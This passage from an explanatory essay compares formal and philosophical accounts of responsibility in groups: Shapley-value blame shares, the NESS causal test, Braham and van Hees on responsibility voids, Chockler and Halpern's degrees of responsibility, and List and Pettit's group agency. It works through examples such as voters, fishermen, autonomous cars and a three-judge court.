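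They also require that adding members never lowers a group's blame, because a larger group could do whatever a smaller group inside it could have done, at the same cost, with the extra members doing nothing. The second step depends on this requirement, which guarantees that nobody's share is negative.

### Dividing the total

For the division they use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for distributing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the members of the full group arrive one at a time, in random order. Each newcomer adds something to the blame of the group assembled so far, and a person's share is the average of what they add over all possible orders. With n people, the share of person j is:

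the sum, over all groups G that contain j, of (|G| − 1)! × (n − |G|)! / n! × [R(G) − R(G without j)]

Here |G| is the number of people in G, and the fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which the rest of G arrives before j and everyone outside G arrives after j.

Take the three voters who all chose U, and suppose that coordination costs nothing. A group again has 1 if its members could have reversed the result by switching together, so a single voter has 0 and any larger group has 1. There are six orders:

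| Order of arrival | Added by voter 1 | Added by voter 2 | Added by voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The voter who comes second adds everything. If voter 3 had voted A instead, voters 1 and 2 could each have changed the result alone, so whichever of them came first would add everything, and voter 3 would add nothing. Voters 1 and 2 would then each have 1/2 of the blame. So when voter 3 joins the harmful side, the other two become less to blame.

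Each voter's share of the blame shrinks as the electorate grows. If five people vote and all choose U, three of them would have to switch to change the result. Whoever joins the group third therefore makes the whole difference, and each voter comes third in a fifth of the possible orders, so each has 1/5 of the blame. With eleven voters each has 1/11, and with a million each has a millionth. The same happens with the fishermen. If all hundred overfish and coordination is free, a group could have saved the stock only if it had at least 91 members, because ten overfishing outsiders would be enough to kill it. Each fisherman comes 91st in one order out of a hundred, so each has 1/100. If two hundred fishermen overfish and the limit is still ten, each has 1/200, which is half as much blame for the same act and the same outcome.

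Friedenberg and Halpern defend the rule with a theorem that H. Peyton Young proved in 1985. Only the Shapley value has all three of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the blame of the group of everyone.
- Symmetry: shares do not depend on names, so people in interchangeable positions get equal shares.
- Strong monotonicity: if a person adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, their share is at least as large.

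Dropping strong monotonicity would not stop the shares from shrinking, because efficiency and symmetry alone give each of n equal contributors 1/n of a fixed total. Anyone who objects to the shrinking shares therefore has to give up efficiency or symmetry, or let the total grow with the number of people.

Efficiency guarantees that members' shares add up to the group's blame only when the group includes everyone. No fifty of the hundred fishermen could have saved the fish, because the other fifty would have killed the stock without them. The first step therefore gives any fifty a blame of 0, but their shares from the second step add up to 1/2. Friedenberg and Halpern reserve "group blameworthiness" for the first number and say that the two need not match.

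Some philosophers doubt that the total can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern report that David Cooper, in 1968, compared collective responsibility to a good stew. The flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, and no single ingredient is responsible for a particular amount of it. They note that Cooper would probably reject efficiency, the requirement that the members' shares of blame add up to the group's total.

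### A committee with different beliefs

In their numerical example, a committee of seven votes on a bill that needs four votes to pass. All seven members think it would be better if the bill passed, but some might gain by voting no, perhaps because of their constituents, as long as it passes anyway. Members 1 to 5 vote no, and the bill fails.

Member 1 believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could apply social pressure, at a cost of 100 each, to raise each person's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000. Friedenberg and Halpern do not state N, but their figures are correct if N is 5,000.

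If member 1 votes no and nobody applies pressure, the bill passes with a probability of 0.544. If all seven apply pressure, each of the other six votes yes with a probability of 95%, and the bill passes with a probability of 0.998. The difference is 0.453 and the cost is 700, so the committee's blame is 0.453 × 4,300 / 5,000 = 0.390. Member 1's share is the average of what she adds to the blame in each of the seven positions in which she could join the group. She adds 0.196 if she joins first, because she could have changed her own vote and put a little pressure on the others, but only 0.003 if she joins last. The average over all seven positions is 0.073.

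The other members' beliefs and costs are the same as hers except where the table says otherwise:

| Member | Difference from member 1 | Blame of the committee | Member's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | changing her own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | pressure adds 3 points per person, not 5 | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | pressure costs 150 per person, not 100 | 0.361 | 0.068 |
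| 5 | the others start at 40%, not 60% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | she voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Surprisingly, Member 3's share of the blame rises slightly if pressure works less well. The committee's blame falls because there was less it could have done, but her vote matters more when the group has few other ways to get the bill through.

Each row uses that member's own beliefs and costs, so the shares in the last column are not parts of one total. The six shares add up to 0.487, while the totals range from 0.157 to 0.560. On member 1's beliefs, the other six each have a share of about 0.053, even though members 6 and 7 voted for the bill, because the calculation uses what she expected before the vote. Blame is a single amount only after someone decides whose beliefs and costs to use. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either the agent's own or those that society considers reasonable. A court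 that wants the shares to add up to a whole would need to choose one set for everyone.

### Trees, hidden information and chance

Baier and colleagues apply the same two steps to decision trees, but leave out cost. They assign a group 1 if it contains a group that is responsible in one of their senses (forward, strategic backward or causal backward), and 0 otherwise. They then use the Shapley value to divide the total among individuals.

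One example from Baier and colleagues is a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the undesired event is that their choices differ. It has the same structure as the case of the two drivers. Baier and colleagues assume that a group knows whatever any of its members knows, including which moves the members have made. The pair of drivers can therefore guarantee a safe pass, while neither driver can alone, and each has half of the forward responsibility. After a crash, each also has half of the backward responsibility, in both senses. On the negligence measure each driver had 0, and on the risk measure each had 1.

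A person's share can depend on the kind of responsibility being measured. In another example, ten marksmen face a prisoner, and they know that exactly one of their rifles holds a live bullet but not which one. Only all ten together can guarantee that the prisoner lives, so each has 1/10 of the forward responsibility. If the man with the live bullet fires, each marksman also has 1/10 of the strategic backward responsibility, since nobody knew more than before. The man who fired the live bullet has all of the causal responsibility, whatever the other nine did.

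Causal shares also depend on what people would have done, so they can differ between two cases in which the same events occur. Suppose that of the four bystanders at the car accident, only the first helps. If bystanders 2, 3 and 4 would have stood by in any case, each has a share of 1/3. Now suppose that bystander 4 would have helped if she had seen bystander 3 help. Bystander 3 alone could then have saved both remaining victims, so her share is 2/3, and bystanders 2 and 4 have 1/6 each.

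(For the vote that A loses by four to seven, the paper gives 1/4 to each of the seven voters who could have reversed the result. This must be a slip. Seven quarters are more than the total of 1, and seven equal voters should have 1/7 each.)

Under this approach, voids, where nobody has a share of the blame, are rare. If everybody together could have guaranteed that the event would not happen, the total is 1, so at least one person must have a share.

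However, the total does not have to be 1. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* covers systems that involve chance, and its main example is two autonomous cars approaching a snowy junction. Each car may fail to stop even if it brakes, with a probability of 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. They crash if neither stops. In the case the paper examines, neither car brakes and they crash.

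Here a group's number is the lowest crash probability that everyone else could still have achieved if the group had behaved as it did:

| Cars that keep their actual behaviour | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| car 1 only | 0.6 |
| car 2 only | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

The cars can arrive in only two orders, so car 1's share is half of (0.6 − 0.12) plus half of (1 − 0.2), which is 0.64. Car 2's share is half of (0.2 − 0.12) plus half of (1 − 0.6), which is 0.24. Their shares add up to 0.88, which the paper calls the attributable value. The other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained if both had braked, and nobody is responsible for it. Car 1 has the larger share because it was more likely to stop, so its failure to brake made more difference.

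### Degrees based on a share of a blocking group

A different use of group membership comes from Yazdanpanah and Dastani, in *Quantified Group Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*. They look only ahead, at who could prevent an outcome. They start from the smallest groups that could guarantee to prevent it, meaning groups from which nobody can drop out, and they give other groups partial credit for overlapping with one of these. The structural degree of a group C is:

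the largest value of (number of members that C has in B) / (number of members of B), over all such preventing groups B

In their example, a congress of ten has five Democrats, three Republicans and two Greens. A bill needs six votes and each party votes as a bloc. The Democrats can stop the bill alone, and so can the Republicans and Greens together. The Democrats' degree is therefore 1, the Republicans' is 3/5 and the Greens' is 2/5.

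The three parties' degrees add up to 2, but the whole congress has a degree of 1, so the degrees are not shares of a total. Yazdanpanah and Dastani prove that the degrees do add up to the whole's degree if a single preventing group is contained in all the others. A group's degree never falls when it gains members.

They add a functional degree for groups that cannot yet prevent the outcome but may be able to later. It is 1 / (k + 1), where k is the fewest steps before the group could become one of the smallest preventing groups. If the bill authorises the president to start a war, the president has no say until congress has voted, which is one step away, so the president's functional degree is 1/2 from the start. The intended reader is someone like an anti-war campaigner deciding where to spend a limited budget. This explains why the degrees can overlap, and suggests that they measure who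 is worth persuading more than who deserves blame.

### Other ways to divide

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several rules for sharing out blame, since the Shapley value is not the only candidate. The agents work towards a common goal over many steps, and the total to be shared is the gap between the best average result they could have achieved and the average result they do achieve. This is blame for average performance, not for a particular event. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out this difference when explaining its own focus on particular events.

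Four of the rules they study give quite different answers for the three voters, if we keep the group numbers from above:

| Rule | Each voter | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution: what the agent could have improved alone | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality: as much blame as possible, but no group gets more than it could have avoided | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index, not scaled to add up to 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

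The two zeros amount to the voters' old excuse. Under max-efficient rationality, no single voter can be given any blame, because none could have avoided anything alone. The unscaled Banzhaf index assigns more blame than there is to share. Each of the three voters gets 1/2, because their vote changes the outcome for two of the four possible groups of the others (counting the empty one).

Triantafyllou and colleagues also want a rule under which an agent's blame does not go up if it changes its behaviour and the result is no worse, while everyone else acts as before. The Shapley value fails this test. For example, two workers are supposed to move a piano, which is worth 10 if both lift and nothing if only one does. Worker 2 sits idle. Worker 1 can either lift her end in vain or sweep the floor, which is worth 1.

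If worker 1 lifts, the pair misses out on 10. Worker 2 alone could have gained all 10 by lifting too, while worker 1 alone could have gained 1 by sweeping. Worker 1's share of the blame is therefore 0.5 and worker 2's is 9.5. If worker 1 sweeps, the pair misses out on only 9, but neither worker could have gained anything by changing alone, so each has a share of 4.5. Worker 1's blame is nine times as high when she sweeps, even though she has done something useful.

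The Shapley value is the only rule with the three properties that lead to it, so no rule can have all three and avoid this problem. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule that rewards improvement, and they accept that it leaves some of the blame unassigned. They also require that uncertainty about what the agents did should never increase anybody's blame. They name this condition after William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their simulations, the rules that assigned more blame in total were typically less robust to such uncertainty.

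### Splitting a role

Suppose a poisoning takes one person to supply the poison and another to pour it. Either could have prevented the death by refusing, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2 of the blame. Now suppose two people do the supplier's job, one buying the poison and the other delivering it, and neither can be replaced. Any of the three could have prevented the death, so each gets 1/3. The person who pours has done what she did before, with the same knowledge and the same effect. But because supplying the poison now takes two people, her share has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, and the suppliers' combined share has risen from 1/2 to 2/3.

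This is the main objection to sharing out blame. It applies to any rule that counts people, and it is why such rules violate independence of group composition. A version of it also applies to Yazdanpanah and Dastani's degrees. The Greens and the Republicans need each other equally to block the bill, but the Republicans have a higher degree only because they have three members instead of two. If each party were a single agent with a weighted vote, both would have a degree of 1/2.

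One could divide the blame among roles first and then among the people in each role. The person who pours would keep her 1/2, and the buyer and the deliverer would get 1/4 each. But this requires deciding what counts as a role, and the choice between one role and a hundred is arbitrary when a hundred fishermen do the same thing.

Defenders of sharing can reply that compensation does have to add up to a fixed total, since a victim's losses should be paid once, not once for every wrongdoer. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Ferey and Dehez (2016), who found that the Shapley value divides compensation reasonably when the damage each wrongdoer does depends on what earlier ones did, and that it agrees with some existing case law. Even where the law lets a victim collect everything from one defendant, that defendant may then recover part of it from the others, which requires working out each one's share.

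I think this reply succeeds for compensation but not for blame. If ten soldiers kill a prisoner, it may be right for each to pay a tenth of what the family is owed. It doesn't follow that each deserves a tenth of the blame that a lone killer would deserve. Baier and colleagues avoid the word "blameworthiness", and they intend their shares only for comparing people within one situation, not across situations. So the shares of 1/100 and 1/200 on the two lakes do not mean that anyone on the second lake behaved less badly. But then the shares don't measure how badly anyone behaved, which is a large part of what people want to know when they ask who is to blame.

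Defenders also appeal to incentives. Suppose U does 90,000 dollars' worth of damage and the three voters must pay according to their Shapley shares, 30,000 each. A voter who had switched to A would have paid nothing, even though U would still have won. So the shares give each voter a reason to vote A. Charging voters by marginal contribution would not, because each voter's marginal contribution is zero. The model in the paper on the two cars includes a similar incentive, subtracting from each agent's reward a penalty proportional to its share.

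The piano example shows that such incentives can encourage the wrong choice. They also weaken as the group grows. If a million people all vote for U and the damage is still 90,000 dollars, each of them owes nine cents, and almost any private reason to vote for U will outweigh that. Each voter's share of the bill stays large enough to matter only if the damage grows along with the electorate.

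## The view that each contributor answers in full for their own part

If a million voters divide a fixed total of blame for U, each has almost none. On a third view, there is no total to divide, and people answer for what they themselves contributed. Braham and van Hees (2009) give this view a precise form in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, a later version of which appeared in *Mind* in 2012. They claim only that a person who meets their conditions bears some responsibility, and they leave open whether responsibility comes in amounts. "In full" therefore means that a person's responsibility is not reduced because others also contributed.

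This view has an obvious difficulty with voting. If no single vote made a difference to the result, as voters have long said to excuse themselves, it is unclear what each voter contributed.

### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Braham and van Hees take their answer from legal theory. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed it in 1959, and Richard Wright developed it into the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of things that actually happened that was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act.

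Suppose all three voters choose U, and we want to know whether voter 1's vote was a cause.

1. Take the set that contains the votes of voters 1 and 2.
2. These two votes are enough, because U wins whatever voter 3 does.
3. Remove voter 1's vote. Voter 2's vote is not enough by itself, because U loses if the other two vote A.

Voter 1's vote is therefore a cause of U's victory, and the same reasoning applies to voters 2 and 3. The set of all three votes does not show this, because any two are enough without the third, but the test requires only one suitable set. If voter 3 had voted A, her vote would not have been a cause, because any set that contains it and is enough for U must also contain the other two votes, which are enough without hers.

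The test holds the group's moves fixed and lets outsiders do anything, which is the reverse of a group deviation. In the vote that A loses four to seven, all seven majority voters are causes, because each belongs to a group of six, and six votes guarantee the result.

In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) show how stricter tests can fail by finding no one responsible. Three men push a car off a cliff, though two would have been enough. None of them has active responsibility, because no man's push guaranteed the fall. None has passive responsibility either, because no man could have prevented the fall while the others pushed as they did. But each has what the paper calls contributive responsibility, which it defines by applying the NESS test to the agents' plans.

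They also prove that every avoidable outcome has at least one contributor, as long as chance plays no part. Everyone's moves together guaranteed the outcome, but an empty set of moves can't guarantee an avoidable outcome. So if we take people out of the set one at a time, at some point removing one person breaks the guarantee, and that person is a contributor.

The test goes wrong when we apply it to conditional plans. In an example from Braham and van Hees, one assassin poisons a victim in the morning. A second assassin plans to shoot the victim in the afternoon, but only if there are no signs of poison, so she never fires. Her plan was still enough to guarantee the death, whatever the first assassin did, so the test counts it as a cause. Braham and van Hees suggest using a decision tree to apply the test to what people actually did.

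Chance causes another problem. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* uses a version of the NESS test to decide whether an agent is responsible, before dividing responsibility with the Shapley value. If neither car brakes at the snowy junction and they crash, both are responsible. But suppose car 1 brakes and slides while car 2 does not brake. Their choices did not guarantee a crash, because car 1 had an 80% chance of stopping. Under this version of the test, neither car is therefore responsible, even though car 2 did not try to stop. One could repair this by counting the slide as part of the sufficient set. Heitzig and Hiller instead drop the NESS test and compare likelihoods.

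### From causing to being responsible

Braham and van Hees set three conditions for moral responsibility. The person must be able to act on intentions and tell right from wrong, her conduct must count as a cause under the NESS test, and she must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

*Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees 2018) makes the last condition precise using avoidance potential. An option's avoidance potential is the probability that someone who takes it will not be a cause of the outcome, given what she believes about the others. A person is responsible if she was a cause and a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential than the option she chose.

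Suppose voter 1 thinks that each of the others will vote U with probability p, independently. If she votes A, she cannot be a cause of U's victory, so the avoidance potential of A is 1. If she votes U, she avoids being a cause only if both of the others vote A, so the avoidance potential of U is (1 − p)². If p is 0.9, this is 0.01. She voted U when A had a much higher avoidance potential, so she is responsible. She is responsible even though U would have won without her vote, because she could have avoided contributing to its victory.

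This changes the old principle that people are responsible only if they had an alternative, since the alternative no longer has to lead to a different outcome. In another of their examples, two snipers fire at the same victim, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. Although the first sniper could not have saved the victim, he could have avoided being one of the killers.

The same reasoning settles the firing squad case without banning beliefs about other people. A soldier who shoots is a cause of the death however many others shoot, and a soldier who holds fire is not, so the probability that the others will fire does not affect the comparison between the two choices.

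Among the hundred fishermen, each one who overfished belongs to some set of ten whose overfishing was enough to kill the stock. Each is therefore responsible if he could reasonably have fished less, and the same would be true with two hundred fishermen. Likewise, splitting the supplier's job in the poisoning between two people does not reduce the responsibility of the person who pours.

A lot depends on the word "reasonably". Braham and van Hees would not blame a herder for overgrazing if keeping his cattle at home meant his family would starve. They also distinguish between a Sunday pleasure drive in a large car and the same drive made to take a woman in labour to hospital. They leave the question of what makes an alternative reasonable to a further moral theory.

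A weakness of their condition is that any difference in avoidance potential satisfies it. Suppose a voter is almost certain that U will lose and votes for it as a protest. If p is 0.001, the avoidance potential of U is 0.998, and that of A is 1. If U then wins, she is responsible, and so is a voter who was sure that U would win. Their theory cannot rank the two without degrees of responsibility, which they deliberately leave out.

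### When nobody is responsible

Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone responsible for it, so several people can cause an outcome and still leave a responsibility void, in which none of them is responsible. *Voids or Fragmentation* gives the example of two friends who have agreed to meet but forgotten to say where. Each must choose between Grand Central Station and Café Central, and each thinks the other equally likely to pick either. They choose different places. Both caused the failure to meet, but neither had an option with a better chance of avoiding it, so neither is responsible. The two drivers on the narrow street are in the same position if each thinks the other equally likely to go left or right.

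The three voters can also produce a void. If each is certain, on good evidence, that the other two will vote A, a vote for U seems to have no chance of helping U win. All three might then vote U in protest and elect it. Braham and van Hees call this kind of void epistemic, because it comes from beliefs that are justified but false. The void disappears if even one voter thinks there is any chance that another will vote U.

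A harder case comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Three workers must decide whether to take a pay cut to buy a safety device. Under their rules, the plan goes ahead if a majority says yes to each of three questions:

| Worker | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Is the pay cut bearable? | Worker's own view of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | against |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | against |
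| 3 | no | yes | yes | against |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | the plan goes ahead |

The plan passes even though every worker opposes it. Pettit concludes that people who think the plan unfair can blame only the group, since each worker can truthfully say that he was against it. Braham and van Hees reply that each worker caused the result and could have avoided this by voting no three times. The workers' responsibility therefore depends on whether one can reasonably expect them to vote against their own beliefs. In their 2009 draft, Braham and van Hees are more willing to expect this when a disagreement concerns interests or values than when a committee of experts is judging facts.

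*Voids or Fragmentation* withdraws, except for committees, the earlier claim that voids (cases where nobody is responsible for a harm) are too rare to matter much. It argues that institutions should rule voids out. If nobody is responsible for a gas leak or a sunken ferry, culpable managers escape blame, and nobody has a reason to prevent the next one.

Ruling voids out has a price, however, which they state as a theorem. It concerns decision procedures with at least three possible outcomes, and it involves three properties:

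- No dictator: nobody can force every outcome they might want.
- Completeness: no feature of an outcome ever lacks a responsible person.
- Uniformity: everyone who is responsible for some feature of an outcome is responsible for the same features.

No procedure has all three. To illustrate a lack of uniformity, suppose a committee must hire Ben, Alice or Charlie. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory and Charlie does not. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. If a member backed Alice, she is responsible for the fact that the job went to someone who works on social choice, because her vote contributed to this and she could have made it less likely by voting for Charlie. She is not responsible for the hiring of a man, because no other vote would have made that less likely. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for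 the hiring of a social choice theorist. The chair is responsible for both. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation.

The proof runs roughly as follows. If a procedure is complete and uniform, everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for every feature of the outcome. Someone who did all she could for Alice cannot be responsible for Alice's defeat, so she is responsible for nothing. When people support different candidates, only the winner's supporters can be responsible. Braham and van Hees show that these supporters could have imposed their choice against any opposition, and that the same argument, applied to smaller and smaller groups, leads to a single person who can impose any outcome.

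Since they reject dictators and want no voids, they accept fragmentation. Fragmentation makes it harder to compare people's responsibility, and people with equal influence may be responsible for different things. It can also separate people's responsibility from their values. In Florida and New Hampshire in 2000, George W. Bush won although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had more votes. On this account, people who voted for Nader are responsible for Bush's victory, because voting for Gore would have had a higher avoidance potential. Had they voted for Gore, they would have been responsible for Nader's defeat. The theory at least distinguishes Gore's voters from Nader's, unlike Heitzig and Hiller's risk and negligence measures, which ignore beliefs about other people's votes.

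Three limits make the theorem less alarming. It counts almost any set of outcomes as a feature that needs a responsible person, though many such features are morally irrelevant. It shows only that some combination of choices could produce a void or fragmentation, and people may never make those choices. It also does not apply to the choice between U and A, because that choice has only two outcomes. There, if no voter is certain how the others will vote, everyone who voted for the winner is responsible for its victory, and there is neither a void nor fragmentation.

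### A degree that falls as the majority grows

Braham and van Hees treat a voter in a landslide like a voter in a close race. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper from 2004, also count both voters as causes, but give them different degrees of responsibility. The degree is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes after which the person's own act would have decided the outcome. Anyone who is not a cause gets 0.

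If a candidate wins by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote already decides the result, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so the degree is 1/6. At 1,001 to 0 it is 1/501. The following table compares these degrees with the shares that each supporter would have if the Shapley value divided a total blame of 1:

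| Result | Cause by the NESS test? | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Sum of the degrees | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | yes | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 7 to 4 | yes | 1/2 | 3.5 | 1/7 |
| 9 to 2 | yes | 1/4 | 2.25 | 1/9 |
| 11 to 0 | yes | 1/6 | 1.83 | 1/11 |

The sum of the degrees changes with the result, so the degrees are not shares. But they shrink when others join in, at first faster than the Shapley shares do. A seventh vote for the harmful option halves the responsibility of the six people who had already voted for it.

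This is odd for a measure of blame, but less odd for another use that Chockler and Halpern have in mind. Suppose a program works if a certain condition holds in at least one of its states, and it holds in three. Each of those states then has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the program can lose any two of them and still work. A low degree means there are backups, which is useful for an engineer to know. It is much less clear that a wrongdoer deserves less blame because other wrongdoers were available as backups.

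Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions do not capture moral responsibility, since they leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. They use "blame" for the degree of responsibility that a person should expect, given what she believes before she acts. In the case of the ten marksmen with one live bullet, the man who fires it has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks that any of the ten rifles is equally likely to hold the bullet, each has a blame of 1/10. This figure is a probability rather than a share of a fixed total, so if one marksman were wrongly certain that his rifle held a blank, his blame would be 0 and the others' would stay at 1/10.

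A voter's degree of responsibility also depends on how the votes are distributed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes, another has one, and both back the winner. If the large voter may split her block, she can divide it evenly, and the single vote then decides the result. That counts as one change, so the small voter's degree is 1/2. If 1,000 people had each held one of those votes, 500 of them would have had to switch to make the small voter's vote decisive, and the small voter's degree would have been 1/501.

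### Measuring contributions over time

In *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, an AAMAS conference paper, Mu and Oren (2026) adopt the idea of contributive responsibility and try to measure it when actions have uncertain results. By their definition, an agent has causal contributive responsibility if it belongs to a group whose combined actions led to an outcome that the group could not have achieved without the agent's actions.

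Three proposed measures compare histories, meaning possible sequences of states and actions. The first divides the number of histories in which a condition holds by the number of all histories. The second adds up the probabilities of the histories in which the condition holds, so likely ones count for more. The third uses entropy, which here describes how fast the number of these histories grows as they get longer.

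Mu and Oren introduce the entropy measure because probabilities become uninformative over long periods. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success in each round. One task requires it to succeed in every round, and another requires it to succeed only once in every hundred. If the system runs forever, the probability of never failing is 0 for both tasks, although the first is much harder. The entropy measure gives 0.5 for the first task and 0.995 for the second.

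Mu and Oren tested their measures on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of up to twenty rounds, in which each player cooperates with a probability of 0.75. The measures gave clearly different results for the same behaviour, which Mu and Oren take as a sign that all of them are useful, but it also means that someone has to choose between them. In the longer version of the work, *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), they say the entropy measure reflects how difficult an outcome is to achieve. Difficulty may matter to a designer who wants a reliable system, but being easy to bring about does not make a harm a smaller wrong. Their numbers are not shares of a total, and they leave any connection with the Shapley value to later work.

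### Legal practices that do not divide by number

Criminal law often treats contributors as this view recommends. Under the doctrine of complicity, someone who intentionally helps another person commit a crime can be guilty of the whole crime. A court may give two accomplices different sentences because they played different parts, but it does not halve a sentence because there were two of them.

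In civil law, joint and several liability lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. Each wrongdoer answers in full to the victim, even if they later divide the cost among themselves.

Neither practice settles the case of the three voters. Complicity usually requires an intention to help, and strangers who vote alike may have no such intention. Joint and several liability partly determines who bears the loss when one wrongdoer cannot pay, which is separate from how much blame each deserves.

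### What the group could have done together

When the two drivers crash, under this view we can judge each driver, neither of whom had a safer option, but not the pair, who could have avoided the crash by both going left. A critic would say this leaves out the most important fact about the case.

Braham and van Hees can answer that what a group could have done usually consists of things its members could have done. If either of the two friends could have phoned to agree on a place, not phoning has a lower avoidance potential than phoning, and both friends are responsible. They similarly argue that a committee member who voted against a harmful decision may still be responsible for it if we include her earlier choice to join, since there might have been no vote if she hadn't joined.

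A result from Parker and colleagues also supports this answer. Suppose everyone chooses a plan under which the harm can never happen in a way that they could have prevented by acting differently, given what everyone else did. If the harm was avoidable, it will not happen, even if the agents cannot communicate. In the election, voting A is such a plan, so three voters who each look after their own responsibility will keep U out without thinking about the group. But the two drivers have no such plan, because either move could lead to a crash. The result therefore does not help in the case the critic cares about most.

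Braham and van Hees have further reasons for not starting with groups. It is hard to say what kind of thing a group is, and harder still to work out from a group's blame what each member should answer for. If membership alone were enough for blame, people would share the blame for whatever their fellow members did. These are good reasons not to pass a group's blame on to all its members automatically, but weaker reasons for refusing to assess the group at all, since an observer can say that two drivers could together have avoided a crash without blaming either of them.

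Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a related worry about the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Some individuals were responsible for the crash, but on leading theories their combined responsibility seems too small for the harm that followed. Someone who denies that individuals' responsibility adds up to a total can reply that there is no total to be too small. This reply is consistent, but it may not satisfy people who expect somebody to apologise or be punished for all of the damage.

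Braham and van Hees hesitate to accept the remaining voids as bad luck. Most people would call it bad luck if two friends failed to meet, but Braham and van Hees point out that some failures of coordination do serious harm, and they mention a case from Indian farming that the economist Samuel Bowles considers a source of poverty. They concede that all the players in a coordination game could together bring about any outcome, and that their theorem may mark the limits of assigning responsibility only to individuals.

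## The view that only organised groups can be blamed as one

Some philosophers deal with the remaining voids by adding another responsible party. If a company or a committee is an agent in its own right, it can deserve blame that none of its members deserves. But most sets of people are not agents. Two strangers who both vote for U have no shared way of forming a judgement, so on this view one can blame each of them but not the pair.

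A common example is the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy from top to bottom, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), the philosopher Christian List thinks the company itself may be to blame in such cases.

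He also warns against arguing for this too quickly. A group doesn't deserve blame just because the blame individuals deserve falls short of the harm, though that shortfall may be regrettable. If an unforeseeable mix of pedestrians in a town centre causes a stampede and nobody did anything wrong, there is no blame to assign, just as there is none after an earthquake. To blame the ferry company, one has to show that it differs from the pedestrians in a way that makes it blameworthy.

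### How a group can hold a view that its members reject

List and Philip Pettit argue for this in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They define an agent, without mentioning human beings, as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on those goals in light of what it represents. Animals and robots can meet this definition, and even a thermostat just about does. List argues that companies and states meet it too. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit on the basis of beliefs about their markets. If scientists cannot explain something without ascribing a property to it, he argues, we have some reason to think it really has that property.

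A sceptic can reply that a group's "beliefs" are only shorthand for what most of its members believe. The usual answer is the discursive dilemma, which goes back to Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager's 1986 work on courts. In one version, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if he did a certain thing and the contract prohibited it.

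| | Did he do it? | Did the contract prohibit it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority answers to the three questions contradict each other. To be consistent, the court must go against a majority on at least one question. It can vote on the first two questions and derive the third answer from them, in which case it finds the defendant liable although two of the three judges think he isn't. Or it can vote on liability and find him not liable, but then it must reject one of the two premises, even though a majority accepts each of them.

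List's own version adds a third condition, that the contract was valid, and the judges vote in the same pattern as the three workers did on the safety device. A court that votes on each condition then finds the defendant liable, although no judge thinks he is. More generally, no democratic procedure for judging several logically connected questions can always follow the majority on each one and also stay consistent.

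A group that has to act consistently must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. Its view depends on the procedure as well as the members' votes, and the same three judges would reach the opposite verdict under another procedure. This is a good reason to deny that the court's view is just the judges' views.

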